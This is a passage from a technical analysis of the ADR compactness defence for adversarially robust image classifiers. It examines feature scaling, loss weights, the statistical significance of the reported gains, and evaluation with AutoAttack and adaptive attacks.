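The entropy loss is harder to justify here than in its original setting. ADR has a label for every image, and cross-entropy already pushes the network towards confidence in the correct one. When the network is wrong, the entropy loss opposes cross-entropy by pushing the network towards more confidence in the wrong label. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 90% for an altered image of a cat, raising that to 99% lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.06. *Virtual Adversarial Training in Feature Space to Improve Unsupervised Video Domain Adaptation* (2020) argues that the entropy penalty can make a model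 extremely confident without moving its boundaries into sparse regions, and reports no improvement from adding it. Bui and colleagues switched it off in two of their three main set-ups.

### The scale of the features

The ADR paper does not discuss the scale of the features, and the analysis below is independent of the paper. Both compactness losses use plain distances, so they depend on this scale, which a network can change without changing anything else.

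Suppose that the first layer of *g* computes *Wz* + *b* from the features *z*. If training halves all the features and doubles *W*, the layer's output stays the same, because (2*W*)(*z*/2) + *b* = *Wz* + *b*. The predictions therefore do not change, and neither do the cross-entropy, entropy and smoothness losses or the accuracy under any attack. But both compactness losses halve. In the worked minibatch, the local loss drops from 1.0 to 0.5 and the global loss from 0.475 to 0.237. The margin condition depends only on ratios, so a falling compactness loss during training is poor evidence that the features have become more compact in the sense that matters for that condition.

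The global loss can also push in the opposite direction. Let $d_w$ be the average distance between two images of the same class and $d_b$ the average distance between two images of different classes. With ten classes of equal size, a random pair shares a class one time in ten, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gb}} = \frac{1}{10}\,d_w - \frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{99}\,d_b = \frac{d_w}{10} - \frac{d_b}{110}.$$

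This is negative once $d_b$ exceeds 11 times $d_w$, and scaling up all the features then lowers the loss without limit. At $d_w$ = 1 and $d_b$ = 12 the loss is −0.009, and multiplying the features by a thousand lowers it to −9.1. If *W* shrinks by the same factor, the predictions again stay the same.

When the local loss is also present, it resists this growth, because larger features mean larger displacements too. With both weights at 1 and an average displacement of $\bar\delta$, the two losses together are negative only if

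$$d_b > 11\,d_w + 110\,\bar\delta.$$

At $d_w$ = 1 and $d_b$ = 12, the average displacement would have to be below 0.009, so the pressure is towards smaller features for most of training. It could reverse late in training, because the features of clean and altered training images collapsed towards the same class means in Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks.

Changing the scale in this way is harmless in itself and can't mask gradients, because the network computes the same function of the pixels. But it is an easy way to reduce the loss during training, so it may replace the harder changes that the loss was meant to produce.

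### What holds the scale in place

On CIFAR-10, ADR has weight decay, a common penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to keep the feature scale from shrinking or growing without limit. Shrinking the features requires a larger *W*, and doubling *W* quadruples its share of the penalty. Enlarging them requires larger weights in *f*, whose penalty grows with the square of the scale, while the gain from a negative global loss grows only linearly.

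Weight decay may still let the features shrink a good deal. Bui and colleagues used a coefficient of 2×10⁻⁴. Suppose that the squared weights on each side of the layer where the features are taken add up to 100, that the penalty is half the coefficient times the sum of squares, and that the two compactness losses total 0.5. The penalty and losses then have their lowest sum when the features shrink to about a third of their size. On MNIST, they trained without weight decay, so nothing in the objective fixed the scale of the features, and only the limited length of training kept it from drifting further.

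Normalising the features is a more direct remedy. The network divides each feature vector by its length, which places every image on a sphere of radius 1. No two points are then more than 2 apart, and with ten classes the global loss cannot go below about −0.014. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) normalises for a related reason, which is that compactness cannot be compared fairly between models if their feature spaces are unbounded.

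Normalising also discards the length of each feature vector, so a network trained with normalised features has to separate classes by angle alone. In the worked minibatch, (1, 0) and (4, 0) belong to different classes but point in the same direction, so they would map to the same point, and (0, 0) has no direction.

It also needs a new setting, a scale factor γ that multiplies the scores before the network turns them into probabilities. If the class weights also have length 1 and there are no bias terms, every score lies between −γ and γ, so at γ = 0.1 a ten-class network could never be more than about 12% confident. Li, Xiao and colleagues found that classification was very poor at this value. At γ = 64 all of their models classified every training image correctly, but the features were less compact and less well separated than at moderate values. A large γ turns small differences in angle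 into near-certain predictions, so the classification loss becomes small long before the classes are compact.

A third option is to use the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance between them. In the worked minibatch, these distances are 1.5 and 3.77, so the ratio is 0.40, and rescaling the features doesn't change it. A year after ADR, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) measured this ratio in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They called the absolute distance within a class "only one side of the coin" and used cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two feature vectors.

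In their measurements of CIFAR-10 networks under a 250-step PGD attack, the ratio of within-class to between-class distance was 0.64 for plain adversarial training and 0.63 for ADR, so ADR's compactness losses hardly changed the relative geometry. A network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls same-class images together relative to the others, had a ratio of 0.49 and larger distances both within and between classes. The same paper found that, compared with standard training, adversarial training draws different classes together as well as tightening each one. ADR's weight of −0.01 on mixed pairs would do little to counter this. The scale problem could also explain ADR's small effect, but the measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations.

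Later work has continued to seek stronger separation between classes. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that standard adversarial training does not directly address the overlap between classes. For each image, its method finds the nearest neighbours from other classes and removes the projection of the image's features onto theirs.

A ratio loss becomes unstable if the classes nearly coincide, as they may at the start of training, because it divides by the distance between them.

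### Which layer

Bui and colleagues placed the cut after the last convolutional layer in their small network and at the penultimate layer in their larger ResNet. Both positions are late in the network, where there is the most displacement to correct. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that displacement grows through the layers, and shows feature maps in which an altered image causes activity in regions with no relevant content.

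A late cut also leaves fewer layers in *g* that could undo the effect of the compactness losses. If *g* is a single linear layer, the distance from a feature vector to the boundary follows directly from the weights. If *g* contains several layers, they can amplify a small remaining displacement, which the compactness losses do not measure. Consistent with this, *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* reports that greater similarity between clean and adversarial features improves robustness, particularly near the end of the network.

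Bui's *Supplementary to "Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness"* directly tests ADR at five positions in a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and finds surprisingly little difference between them. Each cell below gives robust accuracy under 100 steps of ordinary PGD, then under a multi-targeted attack, which tries every wrong label as a target and succeeds if any attempt does.

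| Position of the cut | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 convolutional layers | 93.88% / 92.78% | 36.46% / 21.99% |
| After 3 convolutional layers | 94.38% / 93.59% | 37.05% / 22.44% |
| After 4 convolutional layers (the default) | 95.06% / 94.26% | 37.06% / 22.44% |
| After the 1st fully connected layer | 94.38% / 93.47% | 37.31% / 22.87% |
| After the 2nd fully connected layer | 94.26% / 93.45% | 37.31% / 22.57% |

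The earliest cut performed worst on both datasets, but by at most slightly more than one percentage point. The table gives 37.06% for the default CIFAR-10 configuration, but the same supplement elsewhere gives 36.85% for what appears to be the same configuration under the same attack, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. The supplement predicts that the choice of layer will matter more in larger networks, but does not include a test of this.

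The compactness loss should act on a layer that the classifier uses. Contrastive methods often compute their loss on a projection head, a small extra network attached to the features. In Bui and colleagues' 2021 paper, a head with one linear layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.9% to 41.3%, while a head with two layers and a non-linear step between them lowered it to 39.7%. They reasoned that points that are close after a non-linear projection need not be close in the features the network uses to predict.

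### Which norm, and how much weight

The ADR formulas allow *p* to be 1, 2 or infinity, but the paper does not state which value was used in its experiments. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments would have to check the TensorFlow code that Bui lists on the GitHub account tuananhbui89.

The choice of *p* greatly changes the size of the losses. Suppose a layer has 1,600 features and an attack shifts each of them by 0.01. The displacement is 16 with *p* = 1, which adds up the shifts; 0.4 with *p* = 2; and 0.01 with *p* = infinity, which keeps only the largest shift. The same λ therefore has forty times as much effect with *p* = 1 as with *p* = 2 here. With *p* = infinity, each comparison corrects only the feature that differs most.

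With *p* = 2, the pull on a pair is equally strong at every distance, because ADR uses the distance rather than its square. A given image therefore pulls an outlier in its class no more strongly than it pulls a typical image in that class. For mixed pairs, the push does not weaken as the classes separate, which is why a negative global loss has no lower bound.

Bui and colleagues gave every loss a weight of either 0 or 1, and said that finer tuning could improve the results. The local, global and smoothness losses had a weight of 1 throughout. According to the supplement, the entropy loss had a weight of 1 only for the small network on CIFAR-10. But the main paper describes switching the entropy and smoothness losses on and off together in its MNIST experiments, so it is unclear whether those experiments included the entropy loss.

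The size of the compactness losses depends heavily on the norm, the number of features and their scale, so the effect of giving them a weight of 1 does too. Weight can also matter a lot for the smoothness loss, where scale plays no part. In the 2021 paper, adding the smoothness loss to adversarial training with a weight of 4, and no compactness loss, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.1% to 43.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.8% to 71.2%.

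### Batch size and the number of classes

A minibatch of 128 images contains 8,128 pairs. With ten classes, about 813 of these pairs share a class, and each image has on average 12.7 others of its class to move towards. With a hundred classes, only about 81 pairs share a class, and 28% of the images are the only one of their class in the minibatch. With so few pairs, the estimate of the distance within classes varies widely from one step to the next. Larger minibatches would help, as would drawing several images from each chosen class. In the 2021 paper, Bui and colleagues say their minibatch size of 128 probably limited what their contrastive loss could achieve.

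The value of α does not carry over between datasets either. With *M* balanced classes, the global loss turns negative once $d_b$ exceeds 99/(*M* − 1) times $d_w$. That factor is 11 for ten classes but 1 for a hundred, so on CIFAR-100 the loss would be negative as soon as $d_b$ exceeded $d_w$. Keeping the factor at 11 with a hundred classes would require an α of about 0.9991.

### The computing cost

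Most of the time in adversarial training goes to the attack, and ADR adds no computation there. With ten attack steps, plain adversarial training runs each image forwards and backwards through the network eleven times, ten for the attack and one for the update. ADR also needs the clean image in the update, which makes twelve passes, or about 9% more. TRADES already processes both the clean and adversarial images, so ADR adds no passes to it. A separate virtual adversarial search would have added up to two more passes per image, by Miyato and colleagues' count.

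The pairwise distances are quick to compute within a minibatch but not over a whole dataset. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form 1.25 billion pairs, so ADR computes the global loss on each minibatch separately. Li, Xiao and colleagues avoid pairs by comparing each image with one vector per class. For 128 images and ten classes, that takes 1,280 comparisons instead of 8,128.

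## Reading the gains reported for local and global compactness

In 2020, Bui and colleagues compared ADR with plain adversarial training and with TRADES on MNIST and CIFAR-10. ADR had higher robust accuracy in every comparison, by 0.23 to 8.69 percentage points. The smallest gain was on the network that was already the most robust on CIFAR-10.

### The MNIST ablation

Bui and colleagues ran an ablation to find out what each part of their method contributes. They started from adversarial training with PGD and added local compactness, then global compactness, then the clustering losses. They trained with a budget of 0.3 and tested with 40 steps of PGD and a slightly larger budget of 0.325. An undefended network classified 0.84% of the altered images correctly. Adversarial training raised this to 88.10%, local compactness to 91.43%, global compactness to 94.52% and the clustering losses to 94.96%.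 Clean accuracy stayed between 99.27% and 99.41% in all four defended networks.

When accuracies are this high, the gains are easier to compare as reductions in errors. Local compactness removed 28% of the errors that adversarial training left, global compactness removed 36% of the remainder, and the clustering losses removed 8% of those still left. Together they reduced the error rate on the test images from 11.90% to 5.04%.

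The gain is much smaller at the training budget of 0.3, where the full method raised robust accuracy from 94.15% to 96.55%, or by 2.40 points instead of 6.86. Mądry and colleagues saw the accuracy of their MNIST network drop sharply just beyond its training budget, and a network whose accuracy starts to drop at a slightly larger budget will lead by many points in that region. Bui and colleagues count the later drop as a strength of ADR, which kept about 80% accuracy at budgets between 0.34 and 0.37. This is useful against an attacker who exceeds the expected budget, but it doesn't count under the usual threat model.

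ADR's measured gain also depends on the attack's settings. At a budget of 0.3, doubling the step size from 0.01 to 0.02 increased ADR's lead over adversarial training to 4.0 points, while a separate test with 100 steps of 0.01 gave a lead of 1.93. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the two edges of the budget are 0.6 apart, so an attack that starts near one edge may run out of steps before it reaches the other. Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy on their MNIST network with 40 steps from a single starting point, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. That 3.9-point drop is larger than ADR's 2.40-point gain at the same budget. Restarts would probably lower the accuracy of both ADR and its baseline, but not necessarily by the same amount.

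### The CIFAR-10 results

Bui and colleagues tested a small convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.031. They also ran the multi-targeted attack.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Multi-targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Standard | 75.27% | 12.26% | 0.00% |
| Small | Adversarial training | 67.86% | 33.12% | 18.73% |
| Small | ADR with PGD | 69.09% | 37.67% | 22.58% |
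| Small | TRADES | 71.37% | 35.84% | 18.01% |
| Small | ADR with TRADES | 69.00% | 39.68% | 26.70% |
| ResNet | Standard | 92.51% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet | Adversarial training | 78.84% | 44.08% | 41.20% |
| ResNet | ADR with PGD | 78.43% | 44.72% | 41.43% |
| ResNet | TRADES | 83.27% | 37.52% | 35.05% |
| ResNet | ADR with TRADES | 82.02% | 40.17% | 37.70% |

For the small network, the multi-targeted column is a better measure of robustness than the ordinary PGD column. On the undefended version, the multi-targeted attack found an adversarial example for every image, while ordinary PGD failed on 12.26% of them. The multi-targeted attack also lowered the accuracy of the four defended versions by 13 to 18 points more than ordinary PGD did. ADR still has the highest accuracy in the multi-targeted column, 3.85 points above adversarial training and 8.69 above TRADES.

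The abstract of the ADR paper reports higher accuracy on both clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, however, ADR improved clean accuracy in only one of the four comparisons, against adversarial training on the small network. Its clean accuracy was lower than that of TRADES by 2.37 points on the small network and 1.25 points on the ResNet.

Raising the TRADES weight β also increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. On the ResNet, adding ADR to TRADES raised robust accuracy by 2.65 points, or about 2.1 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of 4.2 points per point lost when they raised β from 0.1 to 1, and 1.1 when they raised it from 1 to 5. ADR's rate falls between the two, so a higher β might have done as well. The TRADES baseline was also weak on this network. Even with ADR, its robust accuracy was 40.17%, below the 44.08% of plain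 adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was higher. Bui and colleagues attribute this to the architecture and the tuning of TRADES.

The size of the ResNet is unclear. Bui and colleagues' supplement labels it "RN-34-10", which normally means a 34-layer network widened tenfold, but lists layers with 16, 16, 32 and 64 filters, which are the narrow widths. It cites the architecture of Mądry and colleagues, whose wide version had 16, 160, 320 and 640 filters and reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Bui and colleagues report 92.51% and 78.84%, so they probably used the narrow version. If so, their 2020 experiments don't show whether ADR helps a large network.

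### Sampling error and training runs

A test set is a sample, and another 10,000 images would give a slightly different accuracy. If a model classifies a share *p* of *n* images correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the adversarially trained ResNet, *p* is 0.4408 and *n* is 10,000, which gives a standard error of 0.50 percentage points. ADR's standard error is also 0.50. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.50^2}$, or about 0.70 points. The ResNet gain of 0.64 points is smaller than this, so it could easily be chance. The 0.23-point gain under the multi-targeted attack is a third of a standard error. On the small network, the gain of 4.55 points is 6.7 standard errors, which sampling alone cannot plausibly explain.

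By the same calculation, the gains from local and global compactness in the MNIST ablation are about 8 and 9 standard errors. The clustering losses add the final 0.44 points, which is only 1.4 standard errors. Bui and colleagues wrote that global compactness and the clustering losses both significantly improved robust accuracy, but their results support this only for global compactness.

These calculations are conservative because both models were tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired comparison uses only the images that one model classified correctly and the other did not. ADR classified 64 more images correctly than the adversarially trained ResNet. If there were 1,000 such images, the standard error would be about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32 images, and the gain would be two standard errors. If there were 2,000, the gain would be 1.4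 standard errors. Bui and colleagues did not publish this number.

Neither calculation covers the variation between training runs. Changing the random seed gives a different network, and the ADR results give one figure per setting with no spread. A few settings appear more than once, such as ADR on the small network, where clean accuracy is 69.09% in the main results and 69.16% in a later test. Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so these figures probably come from separately trained networks, and their closeness is mildly reassuring. But Li and colleagues compared two TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 that differed only in random seed, and their accuracy under PGD differed by 4.3 points, almost as much as ADR's gain on the small network.

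### Could the attacks have missed adversarial examples?

Bui and colleagues gave three kinds of evidence that ADR does not merely mask its gradients. They plotted the loss around individual MNIST digits, tried three attacks with 100 steps each, and ran each attack in both ordinary and multi-targeted forms.

The plots vary an image along two directions, the gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. Around one clean digit, the loss of the adversarially trained network was uneven, and the network misread some neighbouring images as 1 or 4. With local compactness added, the loss surface was smoother and the predictions were correct. The surface was also smoother with local compactness around an altered 3 that both networks read as an 8.

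A smooth loss surface is evidence against gradient masking caused by jagged gradients that misdirect an attack, but the surface could still be so flat that the attack has little gradient to follow. An MNIST image also has 784 pixels, so checking two directions around a few digits leaves most of the allowed perturbations unexamined.

The 100-step tests used the small networks. Each cell gives accuracy under the ordinary attack and then under its multi-targeted form.

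| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ADR | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.87% / 18.74% | 36.85% / 22.71% | 93.13% / 92.09% | 95.06% / 94.26% |
| BIM | 32.89% / 18.71% | 36.82% / 22.69% | 93.00% / 91.70% | 94.86% / 93.99% |
| MIM | 33.00% / 18.59% | 36.96% / 22.56% | 94.05% / 92.63% | 95.41% / 94.56% |

The basic iterative method (BIM) is essentially PGD without the random start. The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds a running average of past gradients, which helps keep its steps in a consistent direction. On CIFAR-10, ADR's gain is between 3.93 and 3.98 points in all six comparisons. This agreement adds less evidence than it may appear to, because all three attacks follow the gradient of the same loss in small steps, and whatever makes one attack fail is likely to make the others fail too. Carlini and colleagues recommend a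 short list of varied, carefully tuned attacks over a long list of similar ones that nobody has adapted to the defence.

The multi-targeted results are more informative. If ADR had made adversarial examples harder to find in the direction PGD usually takes, trying nine target labels should have found some of them and reduced ADR's lead. The lead on CIFAR-10 did not shrink, although each targeted attempt still needs usable gradients.

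*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticises the evaluation of a defence called Sabre for using several nearly identical attacks and no gradient-free or adaptive attack. The ADR paper has the same gaps, and the lack of a gradient-free attack matters most on MNIST, where PGD often gets poor gradients from adversarially trained networks. The critique also faults Sabre's evaluation for understating its baseline, reporting 30% accuracy for adversarial training at a budget of 0.3 when the correct figure was over 90%. The ADR paper avoids this fault, since Bui and colleagues' MNIST baseline of 94.15% is slightly above the 93.2% that Mądry and colleagues measured with the same number of PGD steps.

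### Later tests with AutoAttack

In their 2021 paper on contrastive losses, Bui and colleagues ran a stronger test of ADR and its baselines using AutoAttack, which includes one gradient-free attack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet20, ADR raised accuracy under attack from 36.1% to 38.6% compared with adversarial training, and from 36.3% to 39.5% compared with TRADES. With a ResNet50, it raised accuracy from 38.7% to 41.5% compared with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 0.01, the increases were from 25.7% to 28.6% over adversarial training and from 25.7% to 30.3% over TRADES. Clean accuracy fell in all five comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.8 points.

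AutoAttack is slow, and they ran it on only 1,000 images, so the unpaired standard error of a difference is about 2 points. Four of the five gains are within 1.5 standard errors of zero. But they also tested the same networks with 250 steps of multi-targeted PGD on all 10,000 test images, where the standard error is below 0.7 and ADR gained between 1.9 and 4.7 points. Together, the two sets of results make it likely that ADR really does improve on these baselines.

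The AutoAttack results make it less likely that ADR's gains come only from gradient masking, but they don't rule it out, because AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model. No independent group appears to have published an AutoAttack test of ADR, and no one appears to have published an adaptive attack on it. ADR's code is public, so outsiders could run both.

The 2021 gains are also larger than the 0.64 points on the 2020 ResNet. The networks differ in design, and the group trained the ResNet20 with a different optimiser, Adam, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

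### Which loss produced the gains?

ADR adds four losses to the classification loss, which can be switched on or off in sixteen combinations. The MNIST ablation tests four of these, adding the losses in a single order. A loss added late can only correct errors that remain after the earlier ones, so the gain measured for each loss depends on the order. Local compactness and the smoothness loss are especially likely to overlap, since both compare an image with its altered copy. If the smoothness loss had been added first, much of the 3.33-point gain attributed to local compactness might have been attributed to smoothness instead.

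Even the last step of the ablation is ambiguous, because it may or may not have included the entropy loss.

The 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 used all the components together, except that they left out the entropy loss for the ResNet. ADR gained 4.55 points over adversarial training on the small network and 0.64 on the ResNet. The entropy loss might explain part of this difference, but so might overfitting. With standard training, the small network reached 98% accuracy on its training images and only about 75% on test images. Almost any loss that regularizes such a network could help, and ADR's higher clean accuracy on the small network is consistent with this explanation.

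Bui and colleagues also used t-SNE plots of the feature space as evidence for global compactness. This method flattens many-dimensional data into a plane and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. With adversarial training alone, successful adversarial examples were scattered among the clean images. With both compactness losses, they gathered in sparse regions where the network's predictions were uncertain. But t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between groups, and in the 2021 measurements the ratio of within-class to between-class distance was almost the same for ADR as for plain adversarial training.

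The most direct evidence comes from the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, in which Bui and colleagues also added only the smoothness loss to adversarial training. These are the results for the ResNet20:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Multi-targeted PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 48.1% | 36.4% | 36.1% |
| ADR | 76.8% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 38.6% |
| Adversarial training with smoothness loss | 77.4% | 50.6% | 39.4% | 38.2% |

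The smoothness loss alone accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5 points that ADR gained under AutoAttack. It also does slightly better than ADR under multi-targeted PGD and loses less clean accuracy. Doubling its weight raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 40.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 75.4%. Interpolating linearly between the results at the two weights gives 38.7% under AutoAttack at ADR's clean accuracy of 76.8%, almost exactly ADR's own result. Tuning the weight of the smoothness loss would therefore probably have given the same trade-off on this network without any compactness loss.

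On MNIST, by contrast, robust accuracy rose by 6.42 of the 6.86 points before the smoothness loss was added. The two findings are compatible if compactness and smoothness largely substitute for each other, so that whichever is added first produces most of the gain. Testing this on CIFAR-10 would require a run with ADR's two compactness losses and no smoothness loss, which neither paper reports. The closest available run combines adversarial training with a contrastive compactness loss. This combination lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.1% to 34.7% on the ResNet20, but in a later version of the 2021 paper it raised accuracy from 48.81% to 50.31% on a ResNet18.

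## Testing with a standard attack suite

Bui and colleagues tested ADR in 2021 with AutoAttack, a suite that applies the same four attacks with the same settings to every network. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because most papers tested their defences only with PGD or a weaker attack, and PGD's results depended heavily on the step size and the loss. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies the original correctly and all four attacks fail.

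### The four attacks

Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running the attack longer helps little. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and then shortens them. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it kept the step size at the last check and has found no higher loss since. After halving, it returns to the altered image with the highest loss so far. Each step also repeats a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the large early steps.

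One of the APGD attacks maximises cross-entropy for 100 steps. The other maximises a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and runs for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, these are all the wrong classes.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, and moves the image towards it. It runs for 100 steps on each of nine target classes. FAB uses the gradients of the logits rather than the gradient of the loss, so it can work on some networks where the loss gradient is useless.

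Square Attack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot affect it. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the class scores show that the network is closer to an error. It can query the network up to 5,000 times per image. Random search is usually less efficient than following good gradients. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 53.1% under Square Attack and 44.3% under the DLR attack.

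Combining the attacks helps because they often succeed on different images. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests kept 40.0% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, 32.3% under the DLR attack and 20.4% under Square Attack, while FAB left the clean accuracy of 79.3% unchanged. The four attacks combined reduced accuracy to 18.5%.

### Why a cross-entropy attack can stall

A network turns its logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$ by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For an image *x* with correct class *y*, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

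$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

Suppose the correct class has a logit 200 higher than its nearest competitor. The competitor's probability is about $e^{-200}$, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, a number format that cannot hold positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the competitor's probability as zero and the correct class's probability as exactly 1, which makes every term in the gradient zero.

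PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would not have been a problem. But the sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays where it is and finds no adversarial example, although there may be many within the perturbation budget.

This happened with a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues trained in 2019. The cross-entropy form of APGD lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%, while the DLR attack lowered it to 41.2%. Croce and Hein confirmed the cause by dividing the network's logits by constants of up to 1,000. Division does not change which logit is largest, so the predicted labels stayed the same, but ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy now found far more adversarial examples.

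Defensive distillation has the same side effect because it enlarges the logits, and some compactness methods could too. ADR's entropy loss rewards near-certain predictions, which require large gaps between logits, and pushing classes apart without limiting the length of the features can widen those gaps further. A test that relies on cross-entropy alone could then overestimate the model's robustness.

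### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss so that it would depend only on the relative spacing of the logits. Write $z_{(1)}$ for the largest logit, $z_{(2)}$ for the next and so on. The loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly, and it becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant scales both differences by the same factor, which cancels. The table shows this for three classes, with the correct class first.

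| Logits | Probability of the nearest competitor | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| 210, 10, 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200/210 = −0.952 |
| 260, 60, 50 (each raised by 50) | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200/210 = −0.952 |
| 2.1, 0.1, 0 (each divided by 100) | 0.108 | −2/2.1 = −0.952 |

The shift also leaves cross-entropy unchanged, but dividing the logits by 100 raises the competitor's probability from almost zero to 11%. The DLR loss is the same in all three rows, so an attack that uses it behaves the same way on all three networks.

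The version in AutoAttack aims at a chosen wrong class *t*:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

The denominator has to differ from the earlier one because the target may be the class with the third-highest score. In that case, the original denominator would equal the numerator, and the loss would stay at −1 with zero gradient.

The older Carlini–Wagner loss uses only the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. It does not vanish at a gap of 200, but it still scales with the logits. Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks, using the untargeted DLR loss. Average accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.5% with DLR. Under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy, it was 54.8%, so on average the choice of loss mattered much more than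 the adjustable step size.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks, which always give the same answer to the same image, from papers at recent conferences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. For the other network, the two figures differed by 0.03 percentage points, and its designers had already attacked it with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD variant. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight, including the class-centre defence of Mustafa and colleagues.

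Ordinary adversarial training held up much better. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, and that of TRADES fell from 56.4% to 53.1%. But these drops are about as large as ADR's gains in most of its AutoAttack tests, so comparing one method's accuracy under PGD with another's under AutoAttack could create or hide a gain of that size.

The DLR attack alone lowered accuracy below the reported figure on 45 of the 49 networks, FAB on 39, the cross-entropy attack on 21 and Square Attack on 17. The DLR attack was also the most dependable. It never left accuracy more than 12 points above the level reached by the best single attack on the same network, whereas the cross-entropy attack once left it 89 points above.

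On MNIST, by contrast, Square Attack lowered accuracy below the reported figure on all nine networks. On eight of them, accuracy was also 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than under either form of APGD, and on the ninth Square Attack tied with the DLR attack at zero. Measured with PGD at the same budget, ADR's gain on MNIST was 2.40 points. On four of the nine networks, Square Attack reduced accuracy to more than 2.40 points below APGD's result, so it could plausibly change the comparison between ADR and adversarial training.

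### What a fixed suite can miss

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Because it is fixed in advance, it cannot exploit a weakness that only one defence has. Its code is also public, so a designer who tries many versions of a defence and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may be selecting for whatever makes its four attacks fail.

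In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) measured how much a fixed suite can miss. They collected techniques from earlier adaptive attacks and wrote a program that searches for the best combination against a given network. The program first makes a copy of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing unhelpful gradients with approximations. It then assembles a sequence of three attacks. For each one, it tries 64 combinations of method, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination is left. Each later attack only has to work on images that the earlier ones failed on. Finally, the program checks every result on the original network.

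Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defences. On ten of them, it found adversarial examples for 3.0% to 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was on a network with a detector that rejects suspicious images. This network scored 77.6% under AutoAttack and 26.9% under a sequence of eight discovered attacks. At test time, nearly all of the ten defences used a detector, a random change to the input, or a layer that obscured the gradients.

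By contrast, the search changed robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points for five adversarially trained networks from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Every attack it found was a variant of APGD. This is good evidence that AutoAttack is reliable on such networks, because a ranking by AutoAttack score should favour any network whose robustness AutoAttack overstates.

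A network trained with a compactness loss has no extra component at test time, so it resembles those five more than the other ten. AutoAttack should therefore be a fairly good test of such a network, but the search does not prove this. The search can only combine techniques that its designers put in, and people have sometimes done better. For one of the 24 defences, an attack that Tramèr and colleagues had designed by hand reduced accuracy to 0%, while the search reduced it to 3.1%.

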